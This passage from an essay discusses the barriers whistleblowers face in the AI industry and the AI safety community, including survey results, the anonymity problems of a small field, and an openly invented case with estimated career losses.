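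Few people seem to know about the support available. Labenz reported that in a survey of staff at frontier companies, over 90% couldn't name a single organisation that supports whistleblowers. About half weren't confident that they could tell whether something they had seen was seriously concerning. Every respondent doubted that regulators would understand a concern and act on it effectively. The unanimity suggests a small sample, and awareness may have improved since the interview, but the first finding is evidence that support services haven't yet solved the problem.

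A small field also makes anonymity harder. If only six companies train models of a certain size, a technical question about an unusual training method may reveal which one the questioner works for. An expert who knows the field well enough to answer may also know the team. Even if the experts are trustworthy, the questioner might still decide that asking is too dangerous.

### Reports that the community itself dislikes

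People often suggest safety organisations and their funders as a source of support for those who leave AI companies after raising concerns. They would probably support a researcher who reported that a company had hidden a dangerous test result, because they exist to prevent that kind of thing. Some former employees of OpenAI and Google have founded non-profits, which is consistent with this, but we don't know how many others looked for support and failed to get it.

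The same community may be much less welcoming to someone who reports one of its own members. Suppose a researcher at a safety non-profit with 30 staff discovers that its director softened a critical finding to keep access to an AI company's models. She earns $150,000 and has no equity. Her most likely next employers are other safety non-profits, some of which depend on the same funder and are run by the director's friends. The AI company has no reason to hire her either. Friends who would have praised her for exposing OpenAI may tell her she is damaging an important organisation at a bad time.

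In the formula, her baseline expected loss is about $203,000, or 1.4 years' pay. It rises to about $278,000 if half of her possible employers refuse to hire her, and to almost $600,000, or four years' pay, if she also has to leave the field for work that pays 30% less, even with no equity at stake. The argument about a small community fits her better than it fits the highly paid researchers people usually have in mind, because her losses come from a lack of other employers, while the large losses at frontier companies come from shares that a rival could replace.

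Her case is invented, and the evidence that the community would treat her this way is indirect. In experiments by Curtis and colleagues, participants were more willing to ostracise a person who reported a theft than the thief. Safety researchers may well behave better, since many have thought hard about why people should speak up. But they would be judging an accusation against somebody they know and admire, and that may outweigh their general goodwill towards whistleblowers.
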